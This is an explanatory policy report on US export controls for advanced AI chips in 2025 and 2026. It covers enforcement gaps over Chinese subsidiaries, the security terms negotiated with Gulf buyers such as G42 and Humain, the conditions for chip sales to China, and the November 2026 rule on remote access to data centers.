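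A company in the Emirates still needed licenses, so VEU status would have been valuable to it. But the regulations now contained the 2025 version of the data center program, and BIS did not say in its announcement whether it would judge applicants by that version or the one from October 2024.

On 19 November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to determine whether BIS's press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must send rules covered by that law to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. GAO's opinions do not bind agencies, so its answer could not by itself make BIS resume enforcement. Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make risk-based decisions about how to comply.

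### Could Chinese companies buy through foreign subsidiaries?

Those decisions were riskiest for a supplier whose customer was outside China but had a Chinese parent. Exporters had needed a license to supply such customers since November 2023. BIS later explained that the 2025 rule had moved this requirement for top-class chips from § 744.23 of the export regulations to § 742.6, making it part of the new worldwide license requirement.

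The move made little difference while BIS planned to require licenses for every country. But in May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, and § 744.23 no longer covered top-class chips. On a literal reading, a server maker could now send Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to an Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia without a license.

On that reading, the same subsidiary would have needed a license for a weaker class of chips, ECCN 3A090.b, but not for the strongest ones, because BIS had left the requirement for the weaker class in § 744.23. BIS can hardly have intended this. But a company facing a penalty could have argued that Kessler had told officials not to enforce the rule, and that the requirement for the strongest chips now existed only in that rule.

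BIS's diversion guidance of 13 May 2025 is unclear on whether a customer's parent company still mattered to the license requirement. BIS told suppliers to check whether the customer's ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, which suggests that it did. But the notice BIS gave suppliers to pass on to customers described the requirement only by destination, and Malaysia was not one of the destinations. Miller & Chevalier's summary that month also referred to destinations.

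The issue became public a year later. "The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous paper dated 29 May 2026, circulated in Washington and argued that Chinese companies now had unrestricted access to the best American chips. BIS published its clarification two days later, on a Sunday. It said that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, and that its non-enforcement policy had never covered buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. It cited § 742.6 as its legal basis, so it was relying on text from the 2025 rule to enforce the 2023 requirement.

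Officials disagreed about whether this clarified the rules or changed them. In *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, a BIS official told Bloomberg's Hawkins that there had never been a gap and that any company that had shipped without a license had broken the law. Other officials believed that BIS's own decisions in May 2025 had made such shipments legal until the Sunday notice. The anonymous paper also alleged, without offering evidence, that BIS had confirmed the gap to a company in a written advisory opinion in spring 2026. The BIS official called the allegation false. Asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

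Lawyers mostly accepted BIS's account of the requirement but did not treat the confusion as unreasonable. Crowell & Moring wrote that the guidance closed an ambiguity created by the rollback. Greenberg Traurig, in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, stated that the requirement had remained in force but attributed possible accidental violations to "industry-wide confusion." China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls, though the lawyers and industry insiders in Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) expected the effects to be limited.

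### How many chips went through

Nobody has published a reliable count. A chip industry source told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had bought the chips "very likely at scale". If 200,000 Nvidia B200s were exported, their combined TPP would be about 7.2 billion, or nine times the allocation that the 2025 rule would have given Malaysia for three years. But the export figure comes from one unnamed source, and Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place.

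Nvidia called the gap a "social media story". The company could not have used it for direct sales, because BIS had separately sent it a letter requiring licenses. The gap mattered for the firms that build Nvidia's chips into servers, which is how customers usually buy them. Nvidia said these partners had always behaved as if no gap existed. Some companies did apply for licenses to ship to Alibaba in Malaysia, which shows some caution in the industry, but a server maker that believed the gap existed would have had no reason to apply.

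A New York Times investigation, summarized by Asia Times, gives firmer evidence of the trade in Southeast Asia. It found that Aivres, a California server maker owned by China's Inspur Group, sent at least $5.6 billion of technology to the region between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, and the servers' end customers included ByteDance and Alibaba. However, the 2023 requirement did not prohibit Chinese companies from renting computers from local owners, so the figures do not show how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought.

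BIS allowed "bona fide" data center operators that already had such chips to use, store, service and dispose of them until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide". Without this relief, an operator that learned its servers had arrived illegally would have risked breaking General Prohibition 10 by switching them on. The relief did not mention the companies that had sold the chips. BIS referred those companies to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, and Greenberg Traurig advised exporters to review their recent sales.

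A related dispute concerned chip factories and the separate rule on advanced wafers, which presumed that many chips were controlled. Saif Khan, who worked on both that rule and the 2025 rule in the Biden administration, said non-enforcement had arguably nullified this safeguard, because the presumption matters only if a controlled chip needs a license. The concern was that a factory in Taiwan could legally make advanced chips for a Chinese company. TSMC had unwittingly made millions of them for Huawei through an intermediary. BIS also denied that this gap existed and was considering more guidance.

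### Why BIS left the text in place

BIS could have avoided the dispute over subsidiaries by issuing a short regulation in 2025 that repealed the tiers and moved the requirement back to § 744.23, but it was trying to decide on a replacement. Its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2026), described rescinding only "portions" of the rule and issuing a more streamlined one. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported that by July officials were debating whether to issue a replacement at all, and that having no new rule would give the president more flexibility in trade talks with China.

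In 2026 the administration considered another worldwide requirement for AI chip exports, although it had called the earlier one ill-conceived. BIS sent a rule to the White House for review in late February, and Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described draft regulations that would again have required American approval for virtually all exports of AI chips. Hawkins reported that officials had twice drafted rules that would have made the disputes over subsidiaries and factories obsolete, but BIS had put neither into force by June.

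Keeping the old text had some advantages for BIS. It preserved the legal basis for controlling sales to Chinese subsidiaries, which a careless repeal would have removed. It also preserved the 2025 rule's expansion of American jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad. And if negotiations with other governments had failed, BIS could have resumed enforcement by announcement, although companies that had invested in reliance on its promise would have objected.

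Enforcement suffered most. BIS lacked the buyers' certificates and license applications that the 2025 rule would have produced, so it had much less information to determine whether Chinese subsidiaries had bought the chips. It would also have had trouble punishing a seller, who could cite a year of official silence and government officials who shared the seller's interpretation. Suppliers that had cautiously applied for licenses risked losing sales to those that had not.

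The clarification settled who could receive chips, but it did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips from a Malaysian owner. Liu reported that Chinese technology firms had turned to data centers in Southeast Asia for the computing power to train their next models. BIS did not restrict such remote access until its November 2026 rule (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

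## Security terms set deal by deal in 2025 and 2026

BIS still required licenses for advanced chips going to the Gulf, so it could attach security conditions to each license even after it stopped enforcing Supplement No. 10. The White House and the Commerce Department also negotiated directly with Gulf governments, especially the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders know only what officials and companies have disclosed about the conditions.

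### Approvals for the Emirates

Deal-by-deal security terms predate the 2025 rule. In April 2024, Microsoft signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" with the Emirati AI company G42, in which it was investing $1.5 billion. Despite its name, the agreement was a contract between the two companies, drafted in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. According to Microsoft, the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks.

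The agreement also included penalties that Supplement No. 10 lacked. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024) reported that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries. Such penalties could hurt an operator that already had all the chips it wanted, whereas BIS's main threat was to block future shipments. But enforcement was up to Microsoft, which had invested $1.5 billion in G42.

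On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the 2025 rule, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centers. The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and agreed to improve checks on customers. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promised "robust US security standards" without naming any.

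The Emirates also committed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, according to the White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The same article said the country might be allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. If these were all GB300s, one year's supply would total about 30 billion TPP, almost six times what the 2025 rule would have let a national VEU own in 2027.

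The approvals that followed were much smaller. The table counts each A100, the older Nvidia chip Microsoft uses as its unit, as 4,992 TPP. Microsoft may have converted its newer chips differently.

| Approval | Recipient | Quantity | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden | Microsoft, in the Emirates | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 107 million |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the Emirates | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 302 million |
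| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 billion |
| November 2025 | Humain, in Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 billion |

Microsoft described the safeguards for its September licenses only as "updated and stringent". In October the US government approved more exports to the Emirates, but only for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that G42's licenses were still held up in negotiations, although G42 had obtained licenses under President Biden with its existing security measures.

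G42 got its approval on 19 November. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still undecided at the time.

### G42's measures compared with Supplement No. 10

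Most of the public detail comes from G42, which calls its security system the Regulated Technology Environment. In a press release carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, the company said the system had been approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The right-hand column below combines G42's descriptions with statements by the two governments. G42 gave these descriptions while trying to win or keep American approval, and they may differ from the terms of its licenses.

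| Subject | Supplement No. 10 | Public terms or measures for G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | NIST 800-53 at the FedRAMP High level, with a yearly outside assessment | Controls "aligned with" NIST 800-53 principles |
| Chinese equipment | No dependence on Chinese AI chips and certain network equipment | Only hardware made in Western countries |
| Staff | Checks on past employers | Screening, and no Chinese nationals working at the data centers |
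| Customers | List of customers from national VEUs, and a ban on certain uses | Screening, with campus capacity reserved for approved cloud companies |
| Location of chips | Inventory reports several times a year | Continuous location checks, planned in early 2026 |
| Training large models | Permission needed outside tier 1 | Monitoring that could reveal very large training runs |
| Model weights | Dedicated storage and limits on output rate | None announced |
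| Host government | Agreement required for national VEUs | Framework of May 2025 |
| Investment in the United States | None | Data centers at least as large as those in the Emirates |

Some of G42's measures go further than Supplement No. 10. According to Semafor, the company keeps the computers that run AI physically separate from cameras and cooling systems, so that a hacker who gets into a cooling controller cannot easily reach a server. G42 also announced plans to verify the location of its American chips continuously and to use cryptographic methods to track how customers use them. Without this monitoring, BIS would have to wait for the next inventory report to learn that chips had disappeared. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said in Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* that the approach could be "unprecedented".

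The computer security standard is harder to judge, because a site could be "aligned with" the principles of NIST 800-53 while using far fewer controls than FedRAMP High contains. G42 may well meet the stricter standard, but it did not name a security level or an outside assessor. The ban on Chinese nationals is simple to enforce, but it would not by itself exclude an Emirati who had worked for a Chinese ministry.

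The largest gap concerns model weights. Microsoft uses its chips in the Emirates to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so copies of closed weights are probably in the country. Microsoft's agreement with G42 covers cybersecurity in general, but neither company has described an output limit or dedicated storage for weights.

### From licenses to a list of approved companies

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licenses for many of these shipments. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which otherwise consists of NATO members and other close partners. BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips sent to the UAE but exempted recipients on a new list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google,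 Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The exemption has no limit on quantity. Under the 2025 rule, Microsoft as a universal VEU could have placed at most 7 percent of its computing power in the Emirates, but it can now place any amount there. The Emirati armed forces can also receive chips without a license. BIS's separate controls on weapons uses and restricted parties still apply to everyone on the list.

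BIS set no security standard for the sites in this rule. The "rigorous" requirements of November 2025 were conditions of export approvals, so they don't apply to new chips that a company no longer needs a license to buy. G42 may have made separate promises to the US government, and its agreement with Microsoft may still bind it, but a reader can't learn from the regulations what G42 must do to protect a GB300 it buys today.

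BIS does have leverage, because the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. In the rule's introduction, BIS wrote that the two companies would have to apply for renewed approval if they had not "become U.S. companies" by then. The regulation itself is stricter, because the exemption ends on that date unless BIS gives notice, even if they have become U.S. companies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that BIS did not define what becoming a U.S. company means. That could require a new headquarters, American shareholders or only registration in the United States.

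Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments have no formal role, although each could have blocked a company's VEU application. Licenses for G42 had been contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official said the new system left no room for debate within the administration (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

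### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia did not get the same status, so its companies still need licenses. Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, received approval for 35,000 GB300s the day after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman met President Trump in Washington. The two countries also signed a broad AI partnership on 19 November, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'*.

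Much less is public about Humain's security than about G42's. The Commerce Department described the requirements for both companies in the same brief terms. A US government document that Reuters saw in March 2026 adds only that Saudi Arabia had to give assurances to the US government before it could buy advanced chips. This requirement resembles the agreement that national VEUs would have needed, but the content of the assurances is not public.

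*Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reported in October that Humain planned 84 megawatts of additional computing capacity, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer. At roughly two kilowatts per GB300, including cooling, 84 megawatts could run about 42,000 chips, more than Humain was approved for in November 2025. Humain may therefore need more licenses, unless part of the capacity is outside Saudi Arabia or the American customer has its own licenses.

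### Written conditions for China

BIS published more detailed conditions for chip sales to China than for sales to US partners in the Gulf. It could license Gulf shipments under existing policy, but its regulations set a presumption of denial for China. After the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, BIS had to change those regulations so that it could approve sales routinely. In January 2026, it replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for applicants that met listed conditions.

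The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as an H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000. Nvidia's B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 35,900.

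BIS also limited the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau to half of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had sold one million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Those 500,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion, ten times the three-year allocation of a tier 2 country under the 2025 rule. The exporter must also show that the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.

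Every shipment has to undergo testing in the United States by an independent American laboratory, which can test a sample from each batch. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any of the companies involved. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States to qualify, because BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from other countries. The tests can show that a chip is no more powerful than its maker claimed, but not who uses it after it arrives.

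BIS relies on information from the buyer for that. The exporter has to describe how the buyer checks its customers and confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons uses. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the buyer's intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A large Chinese cloud company might have to identify thousands of customers before receiving any chips. It must also keep prohibited users from accessing the chips or algorithms trained on them.

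The security condition is much weaker than the one in Supplement No. 10. BIS's summary of the rule says the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the regulation only requires the exporter to "describe the physical security" of the site. It does not specify guards, alarms, staff vetting or a computer security standard. BIS can still reject an application if it finds the description inadequate, but buyers cannot look up what it would accept.

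This difference makes some sense because the two sets of conditions address different dangers. BIS wanted sites in partner countries to keep chips and American model weights away from Chinese spies. A data center in Shanghai is already within the Chinese government's reach, and tighter site security would not change that. Quantity limits and customer checks matter more there, although the checks depend heavily on buyers' honesty, and BIS may struggle to verify their answers in China.

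BIS said the new policy was needed to secure the national security benefits of American AI leadership. It expected about 100 more license applications a year. In March 2026 Reuters reported that the security conditions had delayed shipments and might lead China not to buy. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) appeared that November, the day after BIS issued its remote access rule.

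### A draft rule graded by cluster size

In early 2026 BIS considered replacing individual negotiations with a general rule. It sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis saw a document that described requirements that varied with the number of chips.

| Size of installation | Requirement in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | License, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to prevent linking them into larger clusters |
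| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Possible requirement for foreign investment in American AI data centers, or for security guarantees |

The draft had no general exemption for close allies, so a German university buying 500 chips might have needed a license or special software. The AIA exception in the 2025 rule would have let the university buy any number. An analysis by Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that projects above 1,000 chips would probably need US approval before anyone could apply for an export license, and compared this prior approval to the VEU program.

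As Reuters described it, the draft counted chips rather than TPP. A thousand GB300s do almost four times as much arithmetic as a thousand H100s, so the same limit would have allowed more computing power with each new generation of chips. Companies disliked that the 2025 rule allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful. The draft would have avoided this, but it would have controlled computing power less consistently. It did not address model weights.

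Saif Khan, the former Biden official, told Reuters that the draft could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI clusters more secure. But he thought its global scope was too broad, and worried that the administration wanted to use licenses as leverage over allies rather than for security. The Commerce Department replied on X that it was discussing "formalizing" the approach it had used in the Middle East and would not return to the "burdensome" Biden rule.

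The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. Freifeld quoted an American official who said it "was always a draft and remains a draft", and a former official who thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. According to Morgan Lewis, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer planned to replace the 2025 rule and was working on other rules. BIS never put the cluster-size requirements into force, and the rule it issued in November dealt with remote access.

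### Is it better to negotiate each deal?

The administration argues that negotiation can achieve more than a fixed list of conditions can. The Emirates agreed to match its data centers with investment in the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said in a July 2026 press release that the Emirates had reaffirmed this commitment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the Abu Dhabi campus would spread American technology with "strong security guarantees", since American companies would run the data centers. President Trump made spreading American technology a wider policy in July 2025 with an order promoting packages of American AI exports.

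Terms set for an individual deal can also fit the site better. It might have been impossible to require continuous location checks, which G42 planned, of every data center in more than 100 tier 2 countries, but G42 was rich and had a strong reason to please Washington, so it could offer them. BIS can also ask for stricter terms in the next license without amending a regulation. It has an export control officer in the Emirates, which makes promises easier to check there than in many other countries.

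G42's experience suggests, however, that security did not always decide who got chips. Semafor reported in October 2025 that G42's security measures already met industry standards and that the company had few ways to improve them. A month later, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42. The company may have made new promises in private, but the published record contains no security reason for the approval.

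Secret terms make it hard to answer suspicions about other motives. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX, an investment company, had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump's family. MGX had also used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In its July rule, BIS promised to review MGX's license applications favorably. This does not prove that the investments influenced BIS, but a published standard would have let Congress check whether MGX met the same conditions as its competitors.

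BIS has good reason to keep guard schedules and network diagrams secret, but it can publish the general standard, as Supplement No. 10 showed. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy paper that favors larger AI partnerships with the Gulf, discusses publicizing the requirements for G42 and Humain as part of a clearer roadmap for exports. Independent auditors would also need to know the requirements to compare the two companies.

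Negotiation also favors companies with access to senior officials. G42's chairman, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, traveled to Washington repeatedly in 2025, yet approval still took months. The analyst Rachel Ziemba suggested, in a blog post quoted by Semafor, that "bandwidth issues" in the administration might explain the delays. A smaller cloud company in Kazakhstan also needs licenses but could hardly get the same attention.

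Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for other Gulf countries and G42's security measures to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region. A Saudi competitor of Humain could copy the measures G42 has described, but it would have to guess how many NIST controls to adopt and whether to limit the output of its model servers. It could spend a year building the data center before learning during the license review that BIS wanted different measures.

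## What the November 2026 rule requires of foreign data centers

BIS's November 2026 rule focuses on foreign data centers' customers rather than their security. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that will rent a large amount of computing power to companies from China, another D:5 country or Macau. It also requires a license to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American. It repealed most of the 2025 rule, including the system of approved operators and the controls on model weights.

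The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day BIS published it. A 90-day period applies only to data centers that were already renting large amounts of computing power to such companies, though some press reports gave the later date for the rule itself. Companies with pending chip sales have no such period, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that they had 90 days to get licenses. Morrison Foerster does describe a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments that were already on their way. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

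### How Chinese companies got computing power abroad

A Chinese company that could not openly buy the best American chips could either have them smuggled into China, which broke American law, or rent them in another country, which usually did not.

Evidence that Chinese companies rent access to chips goes back several years. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Chinese AI company iFlyTek used cloud providers and other third parties to get access to Nvidia's A100 chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

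The best-known suspected smuggling case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. A related investigation, whose headline appears in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, puts Nvidia chip sales to China through a person connected with Megaspeed at more than $7 billion.

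At about $23,500 per H100, $12 billion would buy roughly 510,000 chips, ten times the three-year allocation that the 2025 rule would have given Singapore. But the reports do not establish how many chips reached China, and the two sums may not measure the same thing. If Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, it may not have broken any export rule.

### Which rentals need a license

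In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network is not subject to its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014. Data centers could therefore serve customers in countries that could not legally import the chips, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In November 2026, BIS used its existing powers to attach the control to the chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to serve the restricted customers on a large scale. Many people had thought BIS would need a new law to make this change. The House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate remote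 access directly.

This method still appears to leave a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia outside the rule, because nobody exports those chips. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the House bill as an attempt to cover computing power hosted in the United States.

The control applies to the top class of AI chips and to the weaker class, ECCN 3A090.b, which the 2025 rule had left out of its worldwide license requirement. It also covers computers containing either class, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. US export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot rely on that exemption here, so the chips are still covered when they are built into a foreign server.

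BIS treats computing power above 12 million TPP as "significant". This threshold equals 758 H100s, about 334 B200s or about 200 GB300s, and is less than half of what any company outside tier 3 could have bought each year under the LPP exception.

Chips with a combined 12 million TPP would take more than two years to perform 10^26 operations, even at full rated speed, so a Chinese developer just under the limit could not train a frontier model in a useful time. But it could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in about four months at a fifth of the chips' rated speed. The limit also applies to customers that only run finished models.

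TPP measures computing speed, not how long a customer rents the chips. If the limit is read literally, a customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, even though the second customer does far more computing.

BIS was also unclear about whether operators must combine the computing power they supply to different customers. Its summary refers to power supplied to "companies" with headquarters in the restricted countries, while a later passage refers to power supplied to "an entity". An operator with ten Chinese customers would add up the power supplied to all ten under the first wording, but might compare each customer with the limit separately under the second. The phrase "aggregate total processing performance" favors adding them up, and a careful operator would do so until BIS explains.

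#### Linked sites

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer's chips over several connected buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A fast connection alone would probably not make two buildings "linked". But large cloud companies usually design their sites to work as a unified whole, so one of them might have to add up its Chinese customers across an entire region. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

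#### Checking who the customer is

An operator must check where each customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as a Chinese customer, but a Malaysian bank does not become one by employing a Chinese engineer.

BIS also expects data centers and chip suppliers to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This is broader than the license test, since a company can have a large Chinese shareholder without having a Chinese parent. The rule covers indirect access and computing power provided "for" a restricted company, so an operator that rents to a small reseller in Singapore should ask who will use the chips. Under the 2025 rule, an operator seeking VEU status had to investigate its own owners in similar detail, whereas it now has to investigate its customers, who may be much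 less willing to answer.

#### Changes after the chips arrive

A supplier has to judge what it knows at the time of the sale. If the data center takes on Chinese customers a year later, the duty to get a license falls on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change. Export rules can treat a new use of an item within a country as a transfer, even if the item stays in the same rack. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale, so it also covers a buyer of secondhand servers.

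Data centers that were already above the limit before 19 November 2026 must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. BIS will review these applications case by case, and four departments can take part in a license decision, so an operator that applied immediately might still miss the deadline.

The legal basis for this demand is uncertain. If an operator bought its chips lawfully and has not changed how it uses them, it is hard to identify a new export or transfer that needs a license. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable". BIS can still refuse the operator new chips, so a growing company would be unwise to rely on the argument that it needs no new license.

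#### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which video a social media user sees next. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The exception could matter a lot to Chinese retailers and social media companies, which need many chips for these systems.

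How a customer uses the chips will be difficult to check, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model. An operator could ask the customer for a written promise, watch for the steady heavy load typical of a long training run, or reserve certain machines for one approved program. Reserving machines would be the most reliable measure but would require the customer's cooperation. Recommendation software and language models also overlap, since a company can use a language model to make recommendations.

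### A Malaysian operator with Chinese and local customers

Suppose a cloud company headquartered in Malaysia, with no foreign parent, has 4,000 H100s at two linked sites, one near Kuala Lumpur and one in Johor. It rents them all out.

| Customer | H100s | TPP | Toward the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian banks, universities and businesses | 2,700 | 42.7 million | No |
| AI developer in Shanghai, using Kuala Lumpur | 500 | 7.9 million | Yes |
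| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, using Johor | 200 | 3.2 million | Yes |
| Chinese online retailer, for product recommendations | 600 | 9.5 million | No, if the exception applies |

The second and third customers together rent 700 H100s, or about 11.1 million TPP. This is just under the limit, so the company needs no license to keep serving them. If the retailer also used its chips to build a chatbot, the total would rise to 20.6 million TPP, and the company would need a license.

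Now the Shanghai developer asks for another 100 H100s, which would bring the total to 800, or about 12.7 million TPP. On the cautious reading, the Malaysian company must get a license before it agrees. If BIS meant the limit to apply to each customer separately, the company would not need one, because the developer would have only 9.5 million TPP. The company would also stay under the limit if it separated the two sites, with 600 of these chips in Kuala Lumpur and 200 in Johor, but it could then no longer move work from a busy site to a quiet one.

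If the company had already been renting out the 800 chips before 19 November 2026, it would have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get its license. If it signed the contract in December, it would not get this grace period.

The company also wants to buy the 10,000 H100s that it could have ordered without a license earlier in the year. It now needs a license, even if it ends every contract with a Chinese customer, because the chips are going to Malaysia. An American competitor could order the same chips for a site next door without a license, unless it planned to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The exemption for American companies covers only the license requirement for the five countries.

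### The five countries

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips would be diverted from them. The Commerce secretary can add a country after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also restored the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so Saudi Arabia and Central Asia are back under the system that began in 2023.

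A license requirement lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave. That could help against a company like Megaspeed, because officials could ask how a new buyer would pay for, house and power the chips. It helps less against a genuine data center that sells some of its servers a year later.

The list is much shorter than tier 2. Poland, India and Switzerland, which would have had fixed limits under the 2025 rule, no longer need licenses for ordinary purchases of advanced chips. Critics of the 2025 rule had wanted something like this, but its supporters had warned that smugglers would move to countries outside the controls, and named India and Latin America as likely places. BIS has included Brazil but not India. The secretary's power to add countries would let the government respond faster than it could by writing a new rule, but only after it had noticed the problem.

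In the five countries, shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no license if the exporter reports them. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, identifies § 743.10 as the reporting section and says the monthly reports began on 1 December 2026. Read literally, the exemption could cover a company headquartered in California with a Chinese parent. Shipments to that company would still need a license under the separate requirement for buyers with parents in D:5 countries or Macau.

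Japanese, German and British cloud companies do not get the exemption. Under the 2025 rule, they could have applied for universal VEU status on nearly the same terms as American companies. A Japanese company that wants to build in Thailand must now apply for a license that an American company would not need. Gayed approves of this advantage for American companies. BIS says it requires licenses because of the risk of diversion. American courts can punish an American parent company for diversion, but BIS could also have exempted companies from close allies that have effective enforcement of their own.

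### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The repeal removed the tiers, the national limits on computing power and the worldwide license requirement. It also removed the AIA and LPP exceptions, the classification for closed model weights and the special rule for models trained abroad. Gayed also lists the 28th red flag among the changes. Under it, cloud companies were expected to question foreign customers training very large models.

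BIS kept two parts that both the chip industry and its regulators needed: the ACM exception, which lets private factories receive chips to build into servers, and the foreign direct product rule, which covers advanced chips made anywhere in the world.

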